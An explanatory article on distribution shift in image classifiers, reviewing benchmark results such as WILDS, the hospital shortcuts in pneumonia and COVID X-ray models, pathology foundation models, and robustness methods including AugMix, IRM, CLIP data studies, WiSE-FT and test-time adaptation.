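WILDS contains ten datasets. These are the results of ordinary training (ERM) on four of them:

| Data | What differs | Measure | In-distribution | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour images (Camelyon17) | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Wildlife photographs (iWildCam) | Camera | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | Year and region | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
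| Online comments (CivilComments) | Group mentioned | Average, then worst-group accuracy | 92.2% | 56.0% |

The wildlife dataset has about 203,000 photographs from 323 automatic cameras, and the classifier must identify the animal in each as one of 182 species. Photographs from new cameras differ in lighting, angle, vegetation and mix of animals. F1 combines precision with recall, which is the share of a species' photographs that the classifier finds. Macro F1 averages F1 over species, so a rare animal counts as much as a common one.

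The four gaps measure different things. For the satellite images, both scores come from the same test images, so the 16-point gap isolates the effect of the training data. For the tumours, the in-distribution score comes from different hospitals, whose images may be easier to classify. For the comments, the gap can appear even if the data doesn't change after training, because it is the difference between a classifier's average accuracy and its accuracy on the worst group, such as toxic comments that mention a particular religion.

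Shifts can also compound one another. In the satellite data, the large differences between regions appeared only when Koh and colleagues also tested on images from later years. On those images, one network scored about 55% for the Americas and 33% for Africa.

These scores come from networks built in 2020 and 2021, so they don't show what current models can do. Even then, the tumour result at the new hospital varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, and some of Miller and colleagues' models reached 95% there. According to the WILDS website, the labelled data and measures did not change when the benchmark was later extended, so newer results are directly comparable with those in the table.

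### Pneumonia detection in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. The table gives the AUC for pneumonia:

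| Training data | New images from the same source | Other training hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources did no worse in Indiana than at either hospital it had trained on. Its AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Its AUC of 0.931 on the two sets combined is misleading because it makes the network look like the best one and the one that lost the most in Indiana.

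The AUC is so high because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. The AUC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without, and at those rates about 73% of the pairs in the combined test set match a Mount Sinai patient who has pneumonia with an NIH patient who doesn't. A rule that always gives Mount Sinai patients the higher score ranks all of these pairs correctly. It gives both patients the same score in the 25% of pairs from a single hospital, and each tie counts as half, so its AUC is about 0.73 + 0.25/2 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested such a rule, which ignores the X-ray, and measured an AUC of 0.861.

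A network can follow this rule only if it can tell the hospitals apart. A separate network trained to identify the hospital was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but most other parts of the image also indicated the hospital. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency patients from those on the wards every time. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, which the researchers noticed only when they later looked through the images.

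To test whether unequal pneumonia rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built five training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital. They varied the rates at the two hospitals but kept the overall rate at 5%.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC on the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
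| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network performed at the hospitals it was trained on, but it did no better in Indiana. This is much stronger evidence about the cause than the first table. The evidence that unequal pneumonia rates made the network worse in Indiana is less certain, because the Indiana data contained only 39 cases and the confidence intervals overlap.

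The hospitals also labelled their images differently. At Mount Sinai, an X-ray counted as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two. Some of the performance loss between Mount Sinai and NIH may therefore reflect different definitions of a positive case.

### COVID-19 classifiers

In many datasets from early in the pandemic, the COVID-19 images came from one source and the rest from another. This is an extreme version of the Mount Sinai problem, because a network that recognises the source can get a perfect score on a test set from the same data without learning anything about the disease. Even the contrast and sharpness of an X-ray, which depend on the machine, can indicate its source.

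DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that recent classifiers relied on confounding factors. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable for clinical use*, the researchers built a network representative of those in dozens of studies and made small changes to it, which gave them hundreds of networks to examine. The networks performed worse on new datasets, and the researchers then looked for the features responsible, such as arrows on the images.

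These COVID-19 models have probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told Imaging Technology News that "clinical use of these models is rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors usually diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one such model, COVID-Net, did reach several hospitals, though possibly only for research.

Performance can also fall without a change of hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, studied a COVID-19 classifier that had an AUC of 0.76 on images from 9,860 patients at one institution, but 0.67 on images from another 5,893 patients there. The second collection ran almost a year later than the first, which could explain the drop, although the two overlapped for most of 2020. The original split into training and test patients may also have happened to be favourable. To explore this,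 the researchers redivided the training data 200 times. They also tried retraining, fine-tuning and regularisation.

### Pathology models that recognise the hospital

A pathology foundation model is a large network trained on huge numbers of microscope images of tissue, mostly without labels. It turns each small piece of a slide, called a patch, into a list of features, and developers then train simple classifiers on those features. In *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) point out that the foundation model's training captures any difference in the images, including differences in staining and scanning. Varied training data may therefore not make the model ignore differences between laboratories.

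de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models on 2,000 patches from five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar features and calculated a robustness index:

R = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

Virchow2 was the only model to score above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and a simple classifier trained on its features identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83%.

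The researchers also examined the mistakes of a nearest-neighbour classifier. They compared breast and colon cancer, for which they had patches from all five centres. If the centre made no difference, about 20% of the misleading neighbours would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did.

Kömen and colleagues extended this work to 20 models, 28 biological classes and 34 centres in a benchmark called PathoROB. Its robustness index has the same name but a different formula:

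RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO counts neighbours with the same class from another centre, and OS counts neighbours with another class from the same centre. Suppose that 25 of a patch's 50 neighbours share both its class and its centre, 5 share only the class, 15 share only the centre and 5 share neither. The older index is 30/40 = 0.75, and the newer one is 5/20 = 0.25. If the older index is above 1, the newer one is always above 0.5 for the same neighbours.

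*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 models scored from 0.463 to 0.877 on the newer index. Models with more training data tended to do better. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, reports that the source hospital could be identified from the models' features with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently labeled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the classifier had associated with healthy tissue.

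However, a model can contain information about the hospital that a classifier doesn't use. A nearest-neighbour classifier can't ignore irrelevant features, because they all affect the distances, but a trained classifier can learn to give them little weight if every hospital supplies a similar mix of diagnoses. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance* (2026) tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours with controlled changes of stain and scanner. Several foundation models were encouragingly robust, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains.

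The most recent results suggest that much of the hospital's signature can be removed. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) used slides of the same tissue prepared with 13 staining procedures and scanned on seven machines. It trained seven models to match each patch with the same spot on a differently prepared slide, choosing from hundreds of spots on that slide. All the candidates share one stain and one scanner, so recognising these doesn't help a model find the match. Phikon-v2's robustness index rose from 0.470 to 0.836 and Virchow2's from 0.861 to 0.909, while average accuracy on the benchmark's classes changed by at most half a percentage point.

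These gains are probably a little overstated, because the researchers used the same index to choose which version of each model to keep. But all seven models also improved on a separate set of 38 cancer classification tasks that weren't used for that choice. Calibration got worse for several of the models, which can matter even when the AUC doesn't change. If a new scanner raised every patient's score by 0.1, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but patients who had scored 0.45 would now be above a threshold of 0.5.

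### Changes over time

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, trained classifiers on older data and tested them on newer data. The table shows the results of ordinary training:

| Task | Same period as training | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Gender from US school yearbook photographs | 98.0% | 79.5% |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Return to hospital within 15 days | 73.0% | 61.3% |
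| Death in hospital (AUC) | 0.909 | 0.729 |
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Field of a research paper, from its title | 53.8% | 45.9% |

The paper reports an average drop of 20%, but the scores in this table fall by 11.5 points on average (counting 0.01 of AUC as a point), or about 15% of their starting values.

Accuracy doesn't always fall steadily with time. The yearbook classifiers, trained on photographs from before 1970, were more accurate on photographs from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986. Fashions and hairstyles don't always change in the same direction, so a model's age alone is a poor guide to how much accuracy it has lost.

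The satellite task in *Wild-Time* uses the same collection of images as WILDS, but accuracy fell by 4 points in *Wild-Time* and by 16 in WILDS. WILDS reports accuracy in the worst region and trains only on images from before 2013, whereas *Wild-Time* averages over regions and trains on images up to 2015. A developer who updated the model every few years and cared only about average accuracy might hardly notice a problem that was serious for users in Africa.

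Yao and colleagues also mention a deployed system that estimated the spread of flu from internet searches, though it was not a deep learning classifier. It did remarkably well in 2008, but by 2013 its estimates were double the true figure.

### When accuracy holds, and which results get published

Some models keep their accuracy on outside data. *Diagnosis and detection of pneumonia using weak-label based on X-ray images* (2023) reports an AUC of 0.995 for a pneumonia model and 0.984 in a second group of patients. The task was to separate pneumonia from normal X-rays, which is easier than separating it from other lung diseases, and the study did not follow the model in routine care. In Zech and colleagues' study, the two networks trained at a single hospital showed no statistically significant loss of accuracy in Indiana. But there were only 39 cases of pneumonia there, so the study could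 easily have missed a moderate loss.

Good results at several hospitals can also be misleading. Zech and colleagues note that a network that relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs may work equally well wherever doctors use drains. An average can hide a group of patients on whom the better models do worse, as in the X-rays that OODSelect found.

The choice of datasets makes losses look more common than they are. WILDS and *Wild-Time* included only datasets with a substantial drop in performance. Koh and colleagues examined several other real shifts but excluded them because the effect was small or had another cause. These included some changes of product category and year in Amazon reviews, of user and year in Yelp reviews, and of location in images for self-driving cars. If half of all real shifts lowered performance by 15 points and the other half had no effect, the true average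 loss would be 7.5 points, but the average in a benchmark that kept only the first half would be 15.

Other incentives keep failures from being published. A company has little reason to publish a test that its product failed, and a hospital that stops using a disappointing model may never write about it. Nobody knows which of these biases is larger. The published cases show that large losses in performance happen, and controlled experiments like the one with unequal pneumonia rates can identify a cause, but neither measures the share of deployed classifiers that are affected. To estimate that share, researchers would have to choose a set of models before deployment, follow all of them and publish every result.

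## What makes classifiers more robust?

Training on broader data has produced the largest gains on natural shifts, although researchers still disagree about why. Altering the training images helps most against corruptions that resemble the alterations and less against others. Methods that look for features shared by several domains have rarely beaten well-tuned ordinary training. A model can also adapt to new data while in use, but the simplest way can make a classifier that is already inaccurate much worse.

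### AugMix

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of images, such as mirrored or cropped ones, without changing the labels. Networks that train on one kind of damage often learn to handle only that kind. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, therefore combined simple operations at random to produce more varied images. Their method treats each training image as follows:

1. Make three copies, and apply between one and three random operations to each, such as rotating or shifting it.
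2. Average the three copies, using random weights that add up to 1.
3. Average the result with the original image, again using a random weight.
4. Repeat these steps to get a second altered version, and penalise the network if its answers differ between the original and the two versions.

Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the network's class probabilities for the three images, and let M be their average. The penalty is proportional to the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

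JS = ⅓ [KL(p₀‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M)]

where KL(p‖M) = Σ p_k ln(p_k/M_k). If a cow-or-camel classifier gives "cow" a probability of 90% on all three images, the divergence is 0. If it gives 90%, 90% and 30%, the divergence is 0.19.

Each part of the method helped on corrupted CIFAR-10 images:

| Training | Error |
|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9% |
| Random operations | 17.0% |
| Random operations and consistency penalty | 14.7% |
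| Random operations and mixing | 13.1% |
| All three (AugMix) | 11.2% |

On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 80.6 to 68.4, and its error on clean images fell from 23.9% to 22.4%. The improvement in mean corruption error is 8 points instead of 12 when measured against the 76.7 that Hendrycks and Dietterich had earlier reported for a ResNet-50 with the same 23.9% clean error. To keep the test fair, Hendrycks and colleagues excluded from AugMix any operations that overlap with ImageNet-C's corruptions, such as noise, blur, and changes of contrast or brightness.

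### Do the gains carry over to other corruptions?

Leaving the exact test corruptions out of training may not be enough to make them new to a network, according to *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021). In one experiment, networks trained on overlaid, slightly shifted copies of images became much better at classifying images with motion blur. Motion blur was not one of the training operations, but the overlaid copies look much like it. Training on colour changes brought no such gain.

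To measure this similarity, they used the features of a fixed network. Let f(t) be the average change that an alteration t makes to those features. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is

min over a in A of ‖f(a) − f̄‖

where A is a large sample of the method's alterations and f̄ is the average of f over examples of the corruption. They took the minimum because a network needs only a few similar examples. When they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (scattered extreme pixels), the error on noisy images stayed low until almost none of the training images were noisy.

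They then trained a network with each of the 512 possible subsets of nine basic operations. For 12 of the 15 standard corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks usually did better on corruptions that resembled their training images.

The more important test used ten new corruptions, which the researchers chose to be unlike those in ImageNet-C but about equally hard for a standard network. The last two columns of the table give the improvement over standard training, in percentage points:

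| Augmentation | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, new corruptions | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| AugMix with DeepAugment | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of an image, did as well as AugMix on ImageNet-C but lost nearly all of its gain on the new corruptions, while AugMix kept about 60%. Five robust models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline, which is further evidence that the new corruptions were not simply harder.

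The remaining gains were uneven. Combining AugMix with DeepAugment, which distorts images by passing them through an altered network, cut the error on one kind of patterned noise by 31 points but on another new corruption by only about 2. Mintun and colleagues recommend testing on a separate set of dissimilar corruptions, much as developers test on separate images.

It is even harder to make classifiers robust to natural shifts. In the study of 204 models, robustness to corruptions barely predicted robustness on ImageNetV2. Mintun and colleagues suggest that gains in robustness will carry over to real photographs whose defects resemble the alterations used in training, but they did not test this.

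### Training in the order of infant vision

Most augmentation methods apply the same mixture of alterations throughout training. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, instead started with poor images and gradually improved them, following measurements of human vision from birth to age 25. Early images are blurred and nearly grey, and lack their weaker patterns of light and dark. The colour at each stage, for example, is

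image = (1 − S) × grey version + S × colour version

where S rises from 0 for a newborn to 1 for an adult.

People usually recognise an object by its shape, whereas standard networks rely heavily on texture. Shown an aeroplane with the texture of elephant skin, most people answer "aeroplane". When shape and texture conflict like this, adults choose the shape about 96% of the time, and a standard ResNet-50 did so 34% of the time. The new training raised the network's figure to 70–90%, depending on the settings. The version that chose shape 70% of the time was 2 percentage points more accurate on ordinary images than the standard network, but one that chose it 83% of the time was about 4 points less accurate.

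Lu and colleagues also tested 16 kinds of image degradation. When the degradation was severe, a network trained the new way was about twice as accurate as a standard one on noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on defects such as pixelation. The blur result is the least surprising, because the early training images were blurred. Noise and weather effects were not part of the training, so those results are better evidence of robustness to unforeseen corruptions.

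The network relied less on shape when the stages were shuffled than when they followed their natural order. Contrast was the most important factor, since improving it alone raised the shape figure to 73%, compared with 41% for sharpness alone. However, the robustness tests used artificial distortions and attacks, so we can't infer from them how much the method would help on newly collected photographs.

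### Invariant risk minimisation

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced IRM, the best-known method for keeping only features whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment, or domain. IRM looks for features Φ and a final classifier w that give a low total loss, with the constraint that w must be the best classifier for those features in each environment separately.

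This is hard to compute, so in practice IRM multiplies the classifier's score by a number w, fixed at 1, and penalises the classifier if changing w would lower the loss in any environment:

minimise Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ (dR_e(wΦ)/dw at w = 1)²]

Here R_e is the average loss in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose 80% of cows stand on grass and 80% of camels on sand at one farm, and the share is 90% for both at another. A classifier that uses only the background gives "cow" a score of +s on grass and −s on sand. With equal numbers of cows and camels and the cross-entropy loss, the derivative is

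s × (σ(s) − a)

where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) is the classifier's confidence and a is the share of animals on the usual background. The derivative is zero at the first farm if the confidence is 80%, and at the second if it is 90%. No single confidence satisfies both, so the classifier can avoid the penalty only by setting s = 0, which means ignoring the background.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimization (IRM) on Colored MNIST, where the task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is below 5. They gave 25% of the images the wrong label, so a classifier that uses only shape can score at most 75%. Colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images. A classifier trained the ordinary way scored 87.4% on the training environments and 17.1% on the test images. One trained with IRM scored 70.8% and 66.9%.

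That result is impressive, but the problem was built to suit the method. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that invariance across the training environments carries over to new ones, but only for linear models and only with enough sufficiently varied training environments. The number required can grow with the number of parameters, although two were enough in this experiment.

### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight methods designed for new domains and found it hard to beat. The comparison used seven image datasets and *DomainBed*, a software testbed for such methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each domain in turn, trained on the others, and tried 20 random settings for every method. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

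With settings chosen using data from the training domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the held-out domains. The best alternative was CORAL, which matches the features' averages and correlations across domains, at 67.2%. IRM scored 66.0%, and group DRO, with domains as the groups, scored 65.5%.

How the researchers chose the settings mattered more than the method, as the IRM results illustrate. The Colored MNIST figures average over all three environments, each held out in turn, so they are not comparable with the 17.1% and 66.9% above.

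| Data used to choose the settings | Colored MNIST, ordinary training | Colored MNIST, IRM | All datasets, ordinary training | All datasets, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Each training domain held out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| The test domain itself | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

IRM had a clear advantage on Colored MNIST only when the researchers used labelled data from the test domain, which a developer facing an unforeseen shift doesn't have. Without such data, a developer who picked the classifier with the highest accuracy on the training environments would pick one that relied on colour, because in the original experiment IRM's accuracy on those environments was about 17 points lower than that of ordinary training.

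Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's version of ordinary training also beat earlier published results, for example with 67.5% accuracy against 65.5% on Office-Home, a set of photographs and drawings of household objects. They attribute this partly to a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning. They do not claim that the other methods are useless, and those methods might benefit from the same changes.

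The results may be disappointing because the extra penalties interfere with learning the task. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) makes this argument and proposes reducing the penalty only as far as possible without raising the training error. This may help when the penalty does interfere, but it is poorly suited to Colored MNIST, where a classifier has to accept a higher training error to ignore colour.

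### What explains CLIP's robustness?

CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a cow", so it needs no further training on the classes. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, but the original CLIP models lose about 6. CLIP models differ from ImageNet models in many ways that could explain the smaller drop, and *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* tested these possible causes separately.

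Training on captions did not cause CLIP's robustness. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained some networks to match these pictures with their text and others to predict the usual class labels. At the same ordinary accuracy, both kinds had roughly the same accuracy on shifted data, far below CLIP's. Starting with the language part of a trained CLIP model raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

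**The wording of the descriptions** was not the cause either. In over a hundred experiments, some wordings raised effective robustness, but only by as much as mixing in random guesses would have.

**The training method** also made little difference. CLIP uses a contrastive loss, which brings matching pairs together and pushes others apart. Networks trained on ImageNet with similar losses gained little or no effective robustness.

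**The choice of images** affected robustness. Fang and colleagues trained a network on 15 million images from YFCC without their captions, then taught it ImageNet's classes using 1.7 million of those images whose captions contained a class name. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted data. CLIP, trained on the same collection with captions, scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two were about equally robust.

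Captions still help indirectly, because they let developers use huge numbers of web images that nobody has sorted into classes. But the experiments compared whole datasets, which differ in more than diversity, and the YFCC models were far less accurate than the best CLIP models. There is therefore better evidence for Fang and colleagues' conclusion that the images matter most than for their view that diversity is the cause. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause an open question.

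### Had CLIP seen the test images before?

CLIP may look more robust than it is because its training data contain pictures very similar to the test images. About 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings, have near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A version of CLIP trained on LAION data correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches with near-duplicates in that data, but only 35% of those least similar to it.

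Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* by retraining CLIP without the images most similar to the test images. For each test image, they measured its similarity to the closest ImageNet training image, then removed every LAION image that was more similar. The remaining LAION images were therefore no closer to the test images than ImageNet's were. They started with about 201 million images, including ImageNet's, and removed 12 million to cover all six test sets.

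| Test set | Accuracy before removal | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.7% | 68.1% |
| ImageNetV2 | 59.7% | 58.6% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50.2% | 44.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 72.9% | 67.9% |
| ObjectNet | 44.0% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 23.3% | 22.2% |

CLIP scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch when only the images too similar to the sketches were removed from its training data. A model trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on the standard ImageNet test set would be expected to score about 14%. Removing the close matches therefore reduced CLIP's advantage from about 36 points to about 31, so they explain only about 5 points of it.

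This does not show that CLIP can recognise sketches without having seen any. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, the procedure removed similar sketches of dogs but left many sketches of cats and chairs. CLIP may have combined what it learned from other sketches with what it learned from photographs of dogs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not remove all sketches, partly because it is hard to say what counts as one, since even a tattoo or a small drawing on a mug might.

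They also found that dropping the 100 million LAION images least like the test images did not reduce accuracy on those tests, so not every kind of variety helps. Most plausibly, web data cover many styles and settings, and CLIP can apply what it learns about a style to objects it has rarely seen in that style. If so, web-scale training helps with shifts that the designers did not plan for, but less with shifts that are absent from the web, such as the distortions in LAION-C.

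### Fine-tuning and weight averaging

Developers often fine-tune a web-trained model on a smaller labelled dataset to improve its accuracy on a particular task. This can make the model less robust, because training encourages it to use any feature that helps predict the new labels, including spurious ones, and does nothing to preserve features that are useful only on other data. Fang and colleagues cite a study by Anders Andreassen and others, which found that effective robustness falls almost steadily during fine-tuning.

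A model's effective robustness can fall while its accuracy on shifted data rises. Suppose its ordinary accuracy rises from 70% to 90% and its shifted accuracy from 66% to 78%. If the baseline is a line on the probit scale with a slope of 0.8 and an offset of −0.32, the expected shifted accuracies are 54% and 76%. Effective robustness therefore drops from 12 points to 2. In a worse case, shifted accuracy falls as well.

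WiSE-FT, a method from Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues, averages the model's parameters before and after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − α) θ_before + α θ_after

Setting α = 0 gives the original model, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. A value in between can keep much of the accuracy gained by fine-tuning and recover some of the lost robustness, with no extra computation when the model is in use.

The earlier score for cows and camels, w_s · s + w_b · b, shows how the average can beat both models. Here s measures the shape, and b is +1 or −1 depending on the background. Let the weights (w_s, w_b) be (2, 0) before fine-tuning and (3, 1) afterwards, so the average with α = 0.5 is (2.5, 0.5).

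| Photograph | Score before | Score after | Score of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-hidden cow on sand (s = 0.3) | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.25 |
| Cow in a misleading pose on grass (s = −0.1) | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.25 |

Each model gets one photograph wrong, while the average gets both right. The averaged model would still fail on a cow on sand with s = 0.1, which the original model classified correctly, so the recovery is only partial. Averaging the parameters is the same as averaging the two models' scores here because the models are linear. The two generally differ in a deep network, where the method works only if the two sets of parameters are close enough together.

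### Adapting to new data during use

Test-time adaptation changes a model while it is in use, based on the unlabelled inputs it receives. Unlike augmentation, it doesn't require the developer to foresee the shift. A common method, TENT, adjusts a small number of parameters to reduce the entropy of the model's predictions, which makes the model more confident about each new batch.

Lowering the entropy of a model's predictions helps if its most likely answers are mostly right. But if the model gives "camel" a probability of 60% for a noisy picture of a cow, lowering the entropy pushes the probability of this wrong answer towards 100%. The entropy is also zero if the model gives "camel" a probability of 100% for every picture.

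Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *From Inference to Adaptation*, compared TENT with newer methods, including their own, called ORIGIN. All of them adapted the same CLIP model to corrupted images. The table shows accuracy:

| Images | No adaptation | TENT | ORIGIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, altered brightness | 84.0% | 90.2% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | 37.7% | 15.2% | 70.9% |
| CIFAR-10, all 15 corruptions | 61.1% | 61.9% | 81.0% |
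| ImageNet-C, Gaussian noise | 11.4% | 5.5% | 21.8% |
| ImageNet-C, all 15 corruptions | 24.5% | 25.3% | 33.4% |

TENT raised average accuracy slightly but lowered it sharply on noisy images, where the model was already usually wrong. Low initial accuracy did not always lead to a loss, however. On pixelated CIFAR-10 images, TENT raised accuracy from 47.2% to 58.5%.

ORIGIN improves its provisional labels before using them to adapt the model. It labels a whole batch at once, using both how well each image matches each class name and how similar the images are to each other. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-100, Yu and colleagues started with a model whose average accuracy was 35.8%. Adapting it with labels from ordinary image-text matching lowered accuracy to 18.0%, while the full method raised it from 35.8% to 50.6%.

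Small batches are a problem for many of these methods. In networks with batch normalisation, TENT rescales each feature using its average over the current batch. With 100 independent images, the standard error of that average is a tenth of the feature's standard deviation, but with 4 images it is half. ORIGIN does not depend on such averages in the same way, but its accuracy also fell with very small batches, because there were fewer images to compare, and with very large ones, because there were fewer opportunities to update the model.

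Even large batches can do harm if they are skewed. Suppose a feature is +1 for cows and −1 for camels. In a balanced batch its average is 0, so subtracting the average changes nothing. If every picture shows a cow, the average is +1, and subtracting it removes the signal that identifies the cows.

ORIGIN's labelling step gives every class the same total weight in each batch. This prevents the model from assigning every image to one class, but it produces wrong labels when a batch really does contain only one class. If there are ten classes and every image in the batch shows a camel, 90% of the label weight still has to go to other classes. Equal weighting suits benchmarks such as ImageNet-C, which contain the same number of images from each class, but it would work badly for a wildlife camera because a single herd could fill a whole batch.
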